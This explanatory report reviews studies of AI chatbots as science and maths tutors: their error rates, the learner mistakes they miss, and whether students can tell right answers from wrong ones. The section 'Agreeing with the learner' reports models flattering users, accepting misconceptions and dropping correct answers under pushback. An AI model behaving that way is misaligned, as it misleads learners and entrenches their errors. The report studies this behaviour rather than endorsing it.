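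Some of these errors depend on the model's instructions as well as its training. Liu and colleagues copied ten of the chatbots and added standing instructions, such as keeping claims within the available evidence and asking for one thing at a time. They had 200 American college students play the part of learners, half with the original chatbots and half with the modified ones. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3% of conversations with the originals and 2.1% with the modified versions. Information overload fell from 39.7% to 7.6%. But the modified chatbots were slightly more likely to give away the full solution too early (9.8%, up from 6.0%). The researchers didn't measure whether anyone learned more.

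### Missing the learner's mistake

A model that tutors can also misjudge the learner's work. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) observed 23 German schoolchildren, aged 9 to 13, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a tutor in December 2025. The children were learning Scratch, a programming language in which they join coloured blocks, and mostly worked on a program that makes a cartoon cat walk in a square. They shared their screens with the model and spoke to it through headsets. The researchers had instructed it to help without revealing the solution.

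The researchers coded 1,170 of the tutor's replies. In 63.8% of the replies, all the factual statements were correct. Another 19.1% were imprecise or misleading because they left something out, such as a reply that told a child the cat must go straight four times but didn't mention the turns. The remaining 17.0% contained a central factual error.

The tutor was much worse at noticing mistakes. Of its 1,170 replies, 603 involved an error, either a real one in the child's program or one the tutor reported that didn't exist. It clearly identified a real error in 25.0% of these 603 replies and missed a real error in 61.5%. It told one child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they weren't. When another child said that the program had not worked at all, it congratulated the child on programming the square. It raised false alarms in only 48 replies, or 4.1% of the total.

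These percentages count replies, so one mistake could be counted many times. If a child placed a block wrongly and the tutor overlooked it for ten replies, the study recorded ten missed errors. The tutor didn't necessarily miss 61.5% of the children's separate mistakes. The share of relevant replies with a missed error ranged from 0% to 82.4% across children, and in the session with none, the tutor raised eleven false alarms. The main coder had also taught the classes, and the researchers give no measure of how closely independent coders would agree.

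Before the lessons, the same researcher had tried the tutor alone in a quiet room with 24 programs, each containing one planted error. It missed the error in only 8 of 51 relevant replies, or 15.7%. In that trial, an adult began by describing the problem clearly. In the classroom, 29.2% of the children's messages had three words or fewer, the most common was "yes", and the microphones picked up other voices. The researchers could not tell whether the tutor had misread the screen, misheard the child or failed in some other way. They had also switched to a newer version of the model between the two trials. Still, the gap is a reason to distrust accuracy figures from tests in which adults write the questions. A science tutor would get just as little information from a child who sends a photo of a circuit and says "it doesn't work".

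Accuracy also depends heavily on which model the tutor uses. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) compared how different models, acting as tutors, replied to students' solutions to maths problems, some correct and some not. A reply counted as factually wrong if, for instance, it changed a number from the problem or invented something the student had not written. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, was factually correct in 96.2% of its replies. GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller and cheaper model, was correct in 38.1%, and in only 15.9% when the student's solution contained a mistake. Two small models that anyone can download scored below 15% overall. GPT-5 marked all the replies, including its own, so its score may be inflated, but the gap between the large and small models is too big for that to explain. A learning app may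 use a small model to save money, and a child using it has no way of knowing.

Models also make the opposite mistake and correct a learner who is right. GPT-4, for example, rejected the Munich student's correct answer of 0.3021 euros. Liu and colleagues describe a chatbot that rejects a valid proof because it differs from the reference answer. In their study, missed errors and false corrections each occurred in no more than 10% of conversations. But a chatbot can miss an error only if the learner makes one and shows it, and many of these users wanted information rather than a check of their work.

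### Agreeing with the learner

Beginners ask many questions that contain a mistake, because they build them from what they already believe. For example, a child may ask "Why does the Moon only come out at night?", when in fact the Moon is often visible during the day. A good answer points this out, while a poor one explains that the Sun's glare hides the Moon until evening, which sounds right because it is true of the stars.

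Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Researchers can measure it by asking a question neutrally, then asking it again with the user's mistaken belief attached. If the model answers only the neutral version correctly, its error on the other version can't be due to a lack of information. Chuck Arvin tested five OpenAI models this way in 2025, in a simulated educational setting where the student mentioned a possible answer. The models tended to switch to that answer. The effect reached 30% in GPT-4.1-nano but only 8% in the larger GPT-4o. A model's accuracy therefore rises when the student suggests the right answer and falls when the student suggests a misconception.

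One cause is the stage of training in which people choose between two answers. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, analyzed a large set of such choices and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Training on these choices rewards a model for agreeing with the user. A false premise also changes which words are likely to come next. In ordinary writing, a sentence that begins "The Moon only comes out at night because" usually continues with a reason.

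Sycophancy can also make a model abandon a correct answer it has already given. The UNESCO and University College London researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented made-up evidence. Global Issues reports that all 15 models abandoned at least some correct answers, and that the researchers could push some into endorsing the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

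Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, so a model that started at 90% would have ended between 55% and 59%. About eight in ten of the answers that changed, rather than eight in ten of all correct answers, did so at the first sign of disagreement. If eight tenths of the lost accuracy came with the first objection, then a plain "I don't think that's right" lowered accuracy by about 25 to 28 points.

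The first objection in the experiment is the part most like a conversation with a child. Few ten-year-olds claim to be climate scientists or invent evidence, but a child who thinks the hole in the ozone layer causes global warming may well object when a chatbot says the cause is carbon dioxide. She will object most firmly where her misconception is strongest. If the chatbot gives way, it withdraws a correct explanation and supports her misconception instead.

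Older models were probably worse. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3, from 2023, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user said they didn't think the answer was right and asked if it was sure. The two studies used different questions and measures, so the improvement is hard to measure.

Current models also differ from one another. Lechtenboerger, Pataranutaporn and Maes, in *EcoEval*, compared eight commercial models on climate questions and found that their sycophancy varied substantially. Other researchers pressed models to accept falsehoods about films and novels. One of them reported in Stuff (2026) that Claude was the most resistant, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. It isn't clear that the same order would hold for science.

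Simply training models to stand firm would create a different problem, because sometimes the learner is right. Liu and colleagues looked for several failures, including chatbots that apologise when a learner points out a skipped step and then repeat the same explanation. A good tutor changes its answer when, and only when, the objection is sound. According to Tom's Guide's *Google claims AI models are highly likely to lie when under pressure*, researchers at Google DeepMind and University College London found that models could be too confident in their first answers, yet quickly lost that confidence when given a convincing counterargument, even a factually wrong one.

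### How small error rates add up

Even a very accurate model will eventually mislead someone who uses it often enough. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one answer is right is 1 − p, the chance that n answers are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one wrong answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A child who asks five questions on each of 200 school days asks 1,000 in a year. With an error rate of 0.1%, roughly the rate in a trial of an AI maths tutor on the British platform Eedi, she can expect one wrong answer in that time, and her chance of getting at least one is about 63%. With higher error rates, she would meet a wrong answer much sooner:

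| Error rate per answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Models make far more errors on some topics and with some learners than others, so the errors are not independent. In Munich, two of the 38 tasks accounted for 64 of the 167 errors, while 13 tasks had none. In the Scratch lessons, the share of fully correct replies ranged from 46.4% for one child to 93.5% for another.

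If a model's errors cluster by topic, a child is less likely to see one, but the effect is worse if she does. Suppose the 1,000 questions fall into 100 topics of ten questions each, and the model gets each topic either entirely right or entirely wrong, again with a 0.1% chance of error. The expected number of wrong answers is still one, but the chance of seeing any drops from 63% to about 10%. A child who does see errors gets ten wrong answers on the same topic, all consistent with one another, so if she doubts one and asks the chatbot again, the second answer will confirm the first.

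## Whether learners can tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones

A child who gets ten wrong answers on one topic that all agree with each other comes to little harm if she notices that something is wrong. Surveys rarely show whether children notice, because most ask how much children trust chatbots. A child may catch most of a chatbot's mistakes or none of them, however much she trusts it. To test whether learners can tell good answers from bad ones, researchers have to show them a mixture and compare how they treat the two.

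### Measuring detection

Suppose a child reads 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, and says after each one whether she accepts it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed in the 1950s, partly for radar operators, describes her judgements with two numbers. Her hit rate is the share of right answers she accepts. Her false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers she accepts, by analogy with an operator who reports an aircraft that isn't there. (Another name for accepting a system's wrong answer is overreliance.) Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", combines the two rates:

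d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formula assumes that each answer seems more or less sound to the child, and that she accepts it if it seems sound enough. If she knows something about the topic, right answers seem sounder to her on average than wrong ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. A d′ of 0 means that she can't tell right answers from wrong ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers and a threshold midway between the two averages, she judges 69% of answers correctly if d′ is 1, and 84% if it is 2.

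Trust moves the threshold and leaves the distance alone. A more trusting child accepts more right answers and also more wrong ones. Here are four invented children:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Doubts nearly everything | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Trusting, but catches most errors | 90% | 30% | 1.8 |
| Wary, and catches nearly all errors | 50% | 5% | 1.6 |

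If 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a child who believes nearly everything would accept 90% of its answers, and a trusting child who catches most errors would accept 89.4%. The first child believes three times as many wrong answers as the second, but a survey of trust could not distinguish them.

A learner also needs to know how far she can rely on the answers she has accepted. Her false trust is the share of wrong answers among those she judged correct. It depends on the model as well as on her. If a share e of all answers is wrong, and she accepts right answers at rate H and wrong ones at rate F, then

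false trust = eF / (eF + (1 − e)H).

When H and F are equal, they cancel out and false trust equals e. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, a tenth of the answers the believer accepts are wrong. The same is true for the doubter, who rejects 80% of the right answers without lowering false trust. For the trusting child who catches most errors, false trust falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.81), or 3.6%.

Children may call a chatbot trustworthy for reasons other than accuracy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Some of the younger ones deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, reasoning that a chatbot does what its maker built it to do. A child who thinks this way could report high trust in a chatbot she knows is wrong.

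### Vague answers in French schools

In a study last revised in March 2026, Abdelghani and colleagues measured d′ in school science. They gave 63 French students aged 14 and 15, from four schools, an hour to work on six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5. Each problem had a short text, a picture and a goal, all on paper so that students could not paste them into the chatbot. Each also had a suggested question, sometimes precise and sometimes vague, which students could use or ignore. Students rated every reply 1 if it was no use, 2 if it gave "general/incomplete information", and 3 if it gave them what they needed. When they were satisfied, they explained the science in up to three sentences of their own.

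The students sent 400 questions in all. The researchers sorted the replies into high-level answers, which explained a mechanism or otherwise took some thought to digest, and low-level answers, which were vague, circular or an isolated fact. Students accepted 75.9% of the high-level answers and 71.4% of the low-level ones. Pooling everyone's ratings gives

d′ = z(0.759) − z(0.714) ≈ 0.703 − 0.565 ≈ 0.14.

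Someone with this sensitivity would judge at most 53 answers in 100 correctly, compared with 50 by guessing. The researchers instead calculated d′ for each student, and the average was 0.07. With 63 students and a standard deviation of 1.2, the margin of error is about 0.3 either way, so the true average could be zero and is unlikely to be much above 0.4.

The paper stresses how much the students differed, but much of the variation is probably due to chance, because each student rated only about six answers. If no student could tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and each rated three of both kinds and accepted about three quarters of the six, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 1.

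The study did not test whether teenagers can spot a chatbot's plausible errors, because an answer could be "low-level" without being false. A reply such as "it floats because of density" would be low-level but contains no error.

A bigger problem is that the researchers counted a 2 as acceptance, along with a 3, even though a 2 meant "general/incomplete". A student who gave a vague answer a 2 had therefore rated it correctly but was counted as accepting it. Students could have given a 3 to 60% of the high-level answers and 30% of the low-level ones, with enough 2s to make up the published totals. If only a 3 counted as acceptance, d′ would then be about 0.8, which is modest but clearly above zero. The paper's percentages combine the two ratings, so they can't rule this out.

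Students rated vague answers at least somewhat useful nearly as often as real explanations. Their later behavior is better evidence that they accepted inadequate answers, because it doesn't depend on the scoring. Only 14 of the 63 students asked any follow-up questions, and they asked 22 in total. On average, students gave a good final explanation for 51% of the problems, although ChatGPT could have helped with all of them if asked well. Limited time may have contributed, because students had about ten minutes per problem.

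Students who wrote their own questions got a high-level answer 38.9% of the time, compared with 84.4% for those who used the precise suggested questions. Students working outside a study don't have these suggestions, so they would have received vague answers more often. Current models write much fuller replies than ChatGPT 3.5 did, so a beginner now is more likely to get too much information than too little.

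Younger children may treat circular answers in a similar way. In the first experiment by Haber and colleagues, a voice assistant competed with another child, and about as many four- to six-year-olds sided with the assistant when its explanations were circular as when they were real. In the second, the assistant competed with a teacher, and more children sided with it when its explanations were real. So children of this age can sometimes tell circular explanations from real ones, but they don't reliably do so when judging a machine.

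### Physics students and the stirred glass

*How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023) reports a study that recruited 102 physics students at the University of Göttingen, most of them in their first semester, and analysed the ratings of 97. The students saw three questions with four answers each and believed that ChatGPT had written all the answers. For each question, the January 2023 version of ChatGPT had written three answers that were wrong, incomplete or misleading, and the researchers had written a correct one in the same style. Students rated each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for language.

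The easiest question, which most of the students had solved a few weeks before, asked whether a solid or a hollow cylinder of the same mass and radius would roll down a slope faster. The solid one does, because more of its mass is near the middle, so less of its energy goes into spinning and more into moving forward. One ChatGPT answer picked the hollow cylinder. Another picked the solid one but wrongly explained that it was harder to set spinning. The students gave the correct solution an average of 4.0 for accuracy, and the overall average of 2.6 across all four solutions implies about 2.1 for ChatGPT's three answers. They gave these answers about 3.6 for language, so good writing did not stop them from marking down the physics. The results were similar for the medium-difficulty question, which was about waves.

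The hardest question was about scraps of paper in a glass of water. When someone stirs the water and takes out the spoon, the scraps gather in the middle of the bottom, though most people would expect the spin to fling them outwards. Tea leaves do the same, and Albert Einstein explained why in 1926.

Anything that moves in a circle needs a push towards the centre. For each kilogram of water moving at speed v at a distance r from the centre, that push is v²/r newtons. In the glass, the push comes from pressure, which is higher at the wall than in the middle because spinning water piles up against the wall. If the water 3 centimetres from the centre moves at 0.3 metres per second, it needs 0.3² / 0.03 = 3 newtons per kilogram, and the water piles up until the pressure supplies that push.

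At the bottom, friction with the glass slows the water to perhaps 0.1 metres per second. This layer needs only 0.1² / 0.03, or about 0.33 newtons per kilogram, to keep circling. But it lies under the piled-up water and gets nearly the same inward push of 3 newtons per kilogram, so it slides towards the centre. Water arrives there from all sides and has to rise. It then flows outwards near the surface and back down the walls. The scraps travel inwards with the bottom layer and stay in the middle because the rising current is too weak to lift them.

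ChatGPT's best-rated answer attributed all this to buoyancy. According to the answer, stirring creates a current that pushes the scraps upwards, then they sink because they are denser than water and come to rest in the middle "due to the natural balancing of the currents". This doesn't explain why they settle in the middle. The researchers thought that the answer contained no wrong statements and only missed the key point, which is generous, since buoyancy doesn't collect anything in the middle of a glass.

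The abstract reports that students rated this answer "just as good" as the correct one. In the detailed results, the two scored about the same on language, but the correct solution scored slightly and significantly higher on accuracy (p = 0.01). Students gave lower marks to ChatGPT's two other answers. One claimed that air bubbles lift the scraps and later escape, and the other that paper becomes less dense as it soaks up water. The students therefore had some success in recognizing definite false claims, even on an unfamiliar problem, but they rated the answer with the fewest definite claims almost as highly as the correct one.

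The set-up probably helped the students, because they could compare four answers to each question, one of them correct, while a learner at home usually gets a single answer. But the correct solution was dense, with terms such as "velocity gradient" and "secondary flow", and a student who couldn't follow it had little reason to prefer it.

### Checking an answer by working it out

Much younger learners were good at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could solve the problem themselves. For *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues used a robot called Pepper in an English primary school in 2023. Its answers came from GPT-3.5, which had got 13 of 29 questions from the Year 3 maths curriculum wholly or partly wrong. The 77 pupils, aged roughly 7 to 11, worked through 20 questions in each session, and the robot gave correct answers to half and faulty answers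 to the rest. For each question, pupils wrote down their own answer, listened to the robot, and marked one of five faces to show whether they thought the robot's answer was right.

The children accepted 598 of 781 right answers (77%) and 67 of 460 wrong ones (15%), which gives a d′ of about 1.8. That is far higher than the figure for the French teenagers, who were about five years older on average, but the tasks had little in common. A child can check the answer to a sum by doing the sum, which isn't possible with an explanation of why it rains.

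The partly wrong answers are closer to what happens in science. On four of these five questions, the model gave the right answer with a wrong explanation, and on the fifth it gave only some of the possible answers. Children who had solved the question themselves accepted 62% of these partly wrong answers, compared with 11% of the answers that were wrong throughout. They seem to have mostly compared the robot's result with their own and accepted the explanation if the two matched.

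*Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) tested students on university physics solutions from a much newer model, GPT-5.1. Each of 38 engineering students saw four multiple-choice questions with the model's chosen option and a brief reason. Two of the four solutions were right and two were wrong. In total, the students accepted only 6 of 76 wrong solutions (7.9%) and 60 of 76 right ones (78.9%). Their d′ was about 2.2, and they erred towards suspicion, rejecting about a fifth of the correct solutions. The paper concludes that engineering students do not reliably detect such errors, which is harsh given that these students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions.

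Four questions are too few to say much about physics in general, and these students knew that some solutions might be wrong. Students who used AI more frequently tended to do worse (correlation of −0.36). Heavy use may make people less careful, or weaker students may use AI more.

The two wrong solutions came from questions that GPT-5.1 repeatedly gets wrong. Deutsch and Oca gave the model screenshots of 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory and let it reply only with a letter. It was right in 76% of 2,000 attempts. On two questions it chose the same wrong option all 100 times, so asking again would not have exposed the error.

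Longer solutions are harder to check. In *VArsity* (2025), thirty students on a power-engineering course examined a solution by OpenAI's o1 in which their teachers had found three errors. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Outside science, *Distinguishing fact from fiction* reports on second-year economics and management students who judged the accuracy of AI answers in an assessment that counted towards their marks. Only 20% identified the false material. Calculating d′ for either group would require knowing how often the same students would have rejected a correct answer.

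All these learners were looking for mistakes, and in several of the studies mistakes were common. The robot Pepper gave a faulty answer half the time, then apologised and read out the correct one, so the children soon became wary. A current chatbot might make only one error in a hundred answers on school science, and people are worse at finding rare things. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool in 2005, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Children who use a good chatbot for homework probably miss a larger share of its errors than the children in the robot study did. In a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, learners reported only about 15% of a chatbot's errors.

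### Biology and chemistry

Evidence about school biology and chemistry comes mostly from what students say about their own habits. Zhou (2026), in *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, interviewed 21 students aged 15 to 18 at two schools in south-west China, all of whom had used AI for science for at least three months. All of them said they compared its answers with what they already knew. One student, who had memorised photosynthesis from the textbook, noticed that a chatbot had swapped its two stages (capturing energy from light, then using it to build sugar). Another doubted any answer that contradicted a chemistry teacher with 20 years' experience.

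Students who knew less said that they could catch only obvious errors. One accepted explanations of new physics concepts if they read smoothly and used the right terms, because the student had nothing to compare them with. Seventeen of the 21 students sometimes looked things up elsewhere, usually in the textbook first, but several skipped this when homework was due the next day. One student put question marks beside doubtful parts to check later, but mostly forgot to check them.

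Interviews like these can't show what share of errors students detect, because students can describe only the errors they noticed. The same bias affects *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), in which university students mostly reported invented references and made-up facts, which a quick search can expose. Detecting flawed reasoning takes knowledge of the subject, so students miss it and don't report it.

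*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) reports that chemistry education researchers have studied AI-written laboratory reports, students' reflections on how reliable chatbots are, and the use of AI to design experiments. They have also had advanced chemistry students check the references a chatbot supplied, of which only about half were real and correctly cited. This is useful practice, but a 15-year-old rarely needs a reference. She needs to know whether an explanation is right, and checking that a source exists won't tell her. For example, a chatbot might say that salt water conducts electricity because salt contains metal, when the real reason is that the water contains charged particles.

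### What prior knowledge does

Most of these findings suggest that people who know a topic are better at judging answers about it, but results from two of the studies seem to conflict with this. Dahlkemper and colleagues asked their students, before showing them any answers, how many points out of six they would have scored on the question in an exam. On the questions about the cylinders and the waves, students who expected more points saw a bigger gap between the correct solution and ChatGPT's answers, as the physics lecturers did, but the estimate made no difference on the question about the stirred glass. In the French study, students who were more confident that they knew about the problems were worse at telling high-level answers from low-level ones (a regression coefficient of −0.35, p = 0.04).

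Both studies relied on students' self-reports, but the physics students had better grounds for their estimates. They were in the last week of term, after months of exercises, and had recently seen the first question with its solution. Few had seen anything like the stirred glass, so a high estimate for that question probably reflected confidence more than knowledge. The French students rated their confidence on a three-point scale, and no test checked it. A 14-year-old who has heard of density may feel she knows about floating, and a vague answer that mentions density will match what she knows.

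Among the engineering students, too, those who were more confident that they could detect AI errors tended to detect fewer of them, although that result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The robot study is more informative because it recorded what each child knew. The counts in Helal and colleagues separate children who had just solved a question from those who had not:

| The child's own answer | Right robot answers accepted | Wrong robot answers accepted | d′ |
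|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 93% | 11% | 2.7 |
| Incorrect | 41% | 18% | 0.7 |

Children who had got the question wrong accepted few of the robot's wrong answers, but they also rejected or doubted most of its right ones, presumably because the robot disagreed with them. This is a problem for beginners, because the right answers they reject would have corrected their mistakes. School year made no significant difference, perhaps because all the questions came from the Year 3 curriculum.

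Learners who work out their own answer first can still miss a chatbot's error if they make the same mistake. One of the power-engineering students in *VArsity* solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, reached the same wrong result, and then didn't know how to proceed. In school science, misconceptions make such agreement more likely. If a child believes that summer comes when the Earth is closer to the Sun, a chatbot's false explanation that repeats this idea will fit what she believes, while the true explanation will contradict it. She could then accept wrong answers on that topic more often than right ones, which in signal detection terms would give her a negative d′.

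Learners may get better at spotting inaccurate content as they get older. In *Trust issues*, Brown and Gummerum (2025) gave young people pairs of science webpages, one with either typing errors or errors of meaning, and recorded which page they relied on for new facts. Participants aged 16 to 20 avoided the faulty page more than those aged 11 to 16 did, and the difference was largest for errors of meaning. Earlier research had found that children distrust pages with typing errors but not pages with false content, just as nine-year-old Caleb expected AI's mistakes to be in its spelling. The older group in Brown and Gummerum's study had also had more science lessons, so it is unclear whether age or knowledge made the difference.

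Learners often use chatbots for the topics they know least about, where they are least able to check the answers. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026) cites a study in which students used ChatGPT as a laboratory partner. Groups with a weaker grasp of physics, or of how language models work, were more likely to accept its answers as true. In *AI in the Classroom*, researchers watched medical students in Britain use ChatGPT to work through patient cases. The students used it mainly when they were stuck. One of its answers wrongly described the binding of protamine, a drug that counteracts a blood thinner, as reversible. The students noticed the error only because a lecture had covered the correct mechanism.

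## Why wrong explanations are believed

The British medical students who read that protamine binds reversibly could compare the chatbot's answer with a lecture. Beginners usually have no such source and must judge an answer by other signs, such as how sure it sounds or whether it gives reasons. A typical chatbot answer is fluent, confident, fairly long and full of reasons, and it comes from a machine reputed to be knowledgeable. To find out which of these features makes people believe an error, researchers have to change one and keep the others the same, which few experiments fully do.

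### How an answer sounds

Ease of reading can make a statement seem truer, but the effect is small. In 1999, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against the background. People judged the easier ones true slightly more often. But good prose does not override what readers know. The physics students in Göttingen liked the language of ChatGPT's wrong answers but still marked down the physics when they knew the topic.

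Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran a better test of tone and length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed each of 301 American adults a model's answers to 40 questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers chose many questions that were hard for the models, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

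In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models normally produced. To measure how far their confidence was from the truth, the researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in band b − share of right answers in band b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in a band and N is the total. If people are 90% confident about a group of answers and 60% of them are right, that group has a gap of 30 percentage points. People's calibration error was much larger than the models' own, which the researchers worked out from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because people thought the models were more accurate than they were.

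People were also poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have been more confident in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so those probabilities contained information about errors that the models' explanations did not convey.

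In the second experiment, the researchers worded the models' answers as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, using a long explanation, a short one or a bare statement of about nine words. Each question appeared in all nine versions, to different people, whatever the model's real confidence. People trusted "sure" answers most and "not sure" answers least. They also had more confidence in long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in short ones (24 to 34 words), and least in the bare statements. The extra words did not help them find the errors. The chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, and the data favoured there being no real difference.

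Comparing the tones is harder than it looks, because asking a model to sound different also changed its reasons. One question concerned a moving cart that hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two carts have the same velocity afterwards. In the long "not sure" version, it added that the carts might not move in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. In the short "sure" version, its reason was that velocity "is conserved in collisions", but the conserved quantity is momentum. If the moving cart has a mass of 1.5 kilograms and a speed of 4 metres per second, its momentum is 1.5 × 4 = 6 units. The two carts together have a mass of 2 kilograms, so they move off at 6 ÷ 2 = 3 metres per second. A beginner who trusted the confident version would get the original question right but would get this speed wrong.

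The length comparison has a similar problem, since longer explanations usually contain more reasons as well as more words. Comparing a bare statement with a short explanation mainly tests the effect of giving any reason.

### Reasons that persuade

An explanation can seem better when it includes a detail that explains nothing. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of findings in psychology, some of which included an irrelevant sentence about the brain. People without expertise found the bad explanations more satisfying with the brain sentence, while experts did not. A child may likewise find a bad explanation more satisfying if it includes the word "density".

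Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked which kinds of explanation make people believe wrong answers. They recruited high-school graduates online, aiming for people who knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer. Each person saw eight problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, with four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model. Participants received a base payment plus 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

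The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the long working it generated before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth group read an explanation of why the answer was correct, which a different model had written afterwards. The last group read a two-sided explanation, with reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

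The researchers measured false trust, the number of wrong answers judged correct divided by the number of all answers judged correct. With only the answer, people accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. As there were equal numbers of each, false trust was 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3%. The table gives the results for all five groups, with d′ worked out from the two acceptance rates:

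| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | – |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 83.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | 64.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 72.4% |

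In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and almost the same share of wrong ones. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was higher with every kind of explanation, and as high with the trace as with the two-sided explanation. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and supporting explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust was highest with the answer alone, yet the paper states that traces and supporting explanations significantly increased it by comparison. A footnote attributes the high false trust with the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge, but the experiment set out to study people with limited knowledge.

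The supporting explanation comes closest to the paper's description. It raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, but of right ones by almost 14. With about 100 judgements of each kind per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 13 or 14 points, and probably more because each person made several judgements. The 4-point increase could therefore easily be chance, as could the fall of about 7 points with two-sided explanations. The paper gives no significance tests for any of these differences.

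Other studies give firmer evidence that giving people reasons makes them more likely to accept errors. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations from language models led people to rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. Bansal and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2021 with older kinds of AI. Whether explanations are bad for learners overall depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the acceptance rates in the table held for a chatbot that gets 10 answers in 1,000 wrong. For every 1,000 answers, adding a supporting explanation would lead people to accept about 135 more right answers and, on average, less than 0.5 more wrong ones.

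The paper's later analyses are more relevant to beginners because they separate out the problems that participants said, before seeing the answer, they could not solve. On these problems, participants judged 46.7% of bare answers correctly. Adding a supporting explanation raised this only to 51.2%, about the same as guessing, and false trust hardly changed, from 54.3% to 53.6%. With the reasoning trace, 58.9% of judgements were correct and false trust was 43.9%, slightly better than with the two-sided explanation. These groups are smaller than those in the main table, so the ranking may mean little, but an explanation that only supported the answer seems to have been of little use to the people who knew least.

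After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they did not. Their judgements were right 55.8% of the time when they found the trace helpful, compared with 66.7% when they did not. A feeling of understanding may have led people to accept the answer. But the question came after the judgement, so some people may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

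People rated supporting explanations helpful most often, at 83.0% compared with 56.5% for traces, but they judged answers slightly better with traces. A raw trace is long and full of restarts and repeated checks, so a summary is much easier to read. Yet people accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, with the summary than with the trace. This is some evidence against fluency as the main reason people believe wrong explanations.

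Two-sided explanations remain a sensible idea, even if this experiment was too small to show that they work. A case against "summer comes when the Earth is closer to the Sun" could mention that Sydney has summer in January, a fact a child can use. The study's explanations were often less specific. In one example, the model answered a calculus problem correctly, and the case against its answer mostly listed mistakes somebody might make, such as forgetting to halve a number. The same instructions would produce a case against the true explanation of the seasons, and a child would have to dismiss that case. Two-sided explanations could also be twice as long as the others, with up to 250 words for each side.

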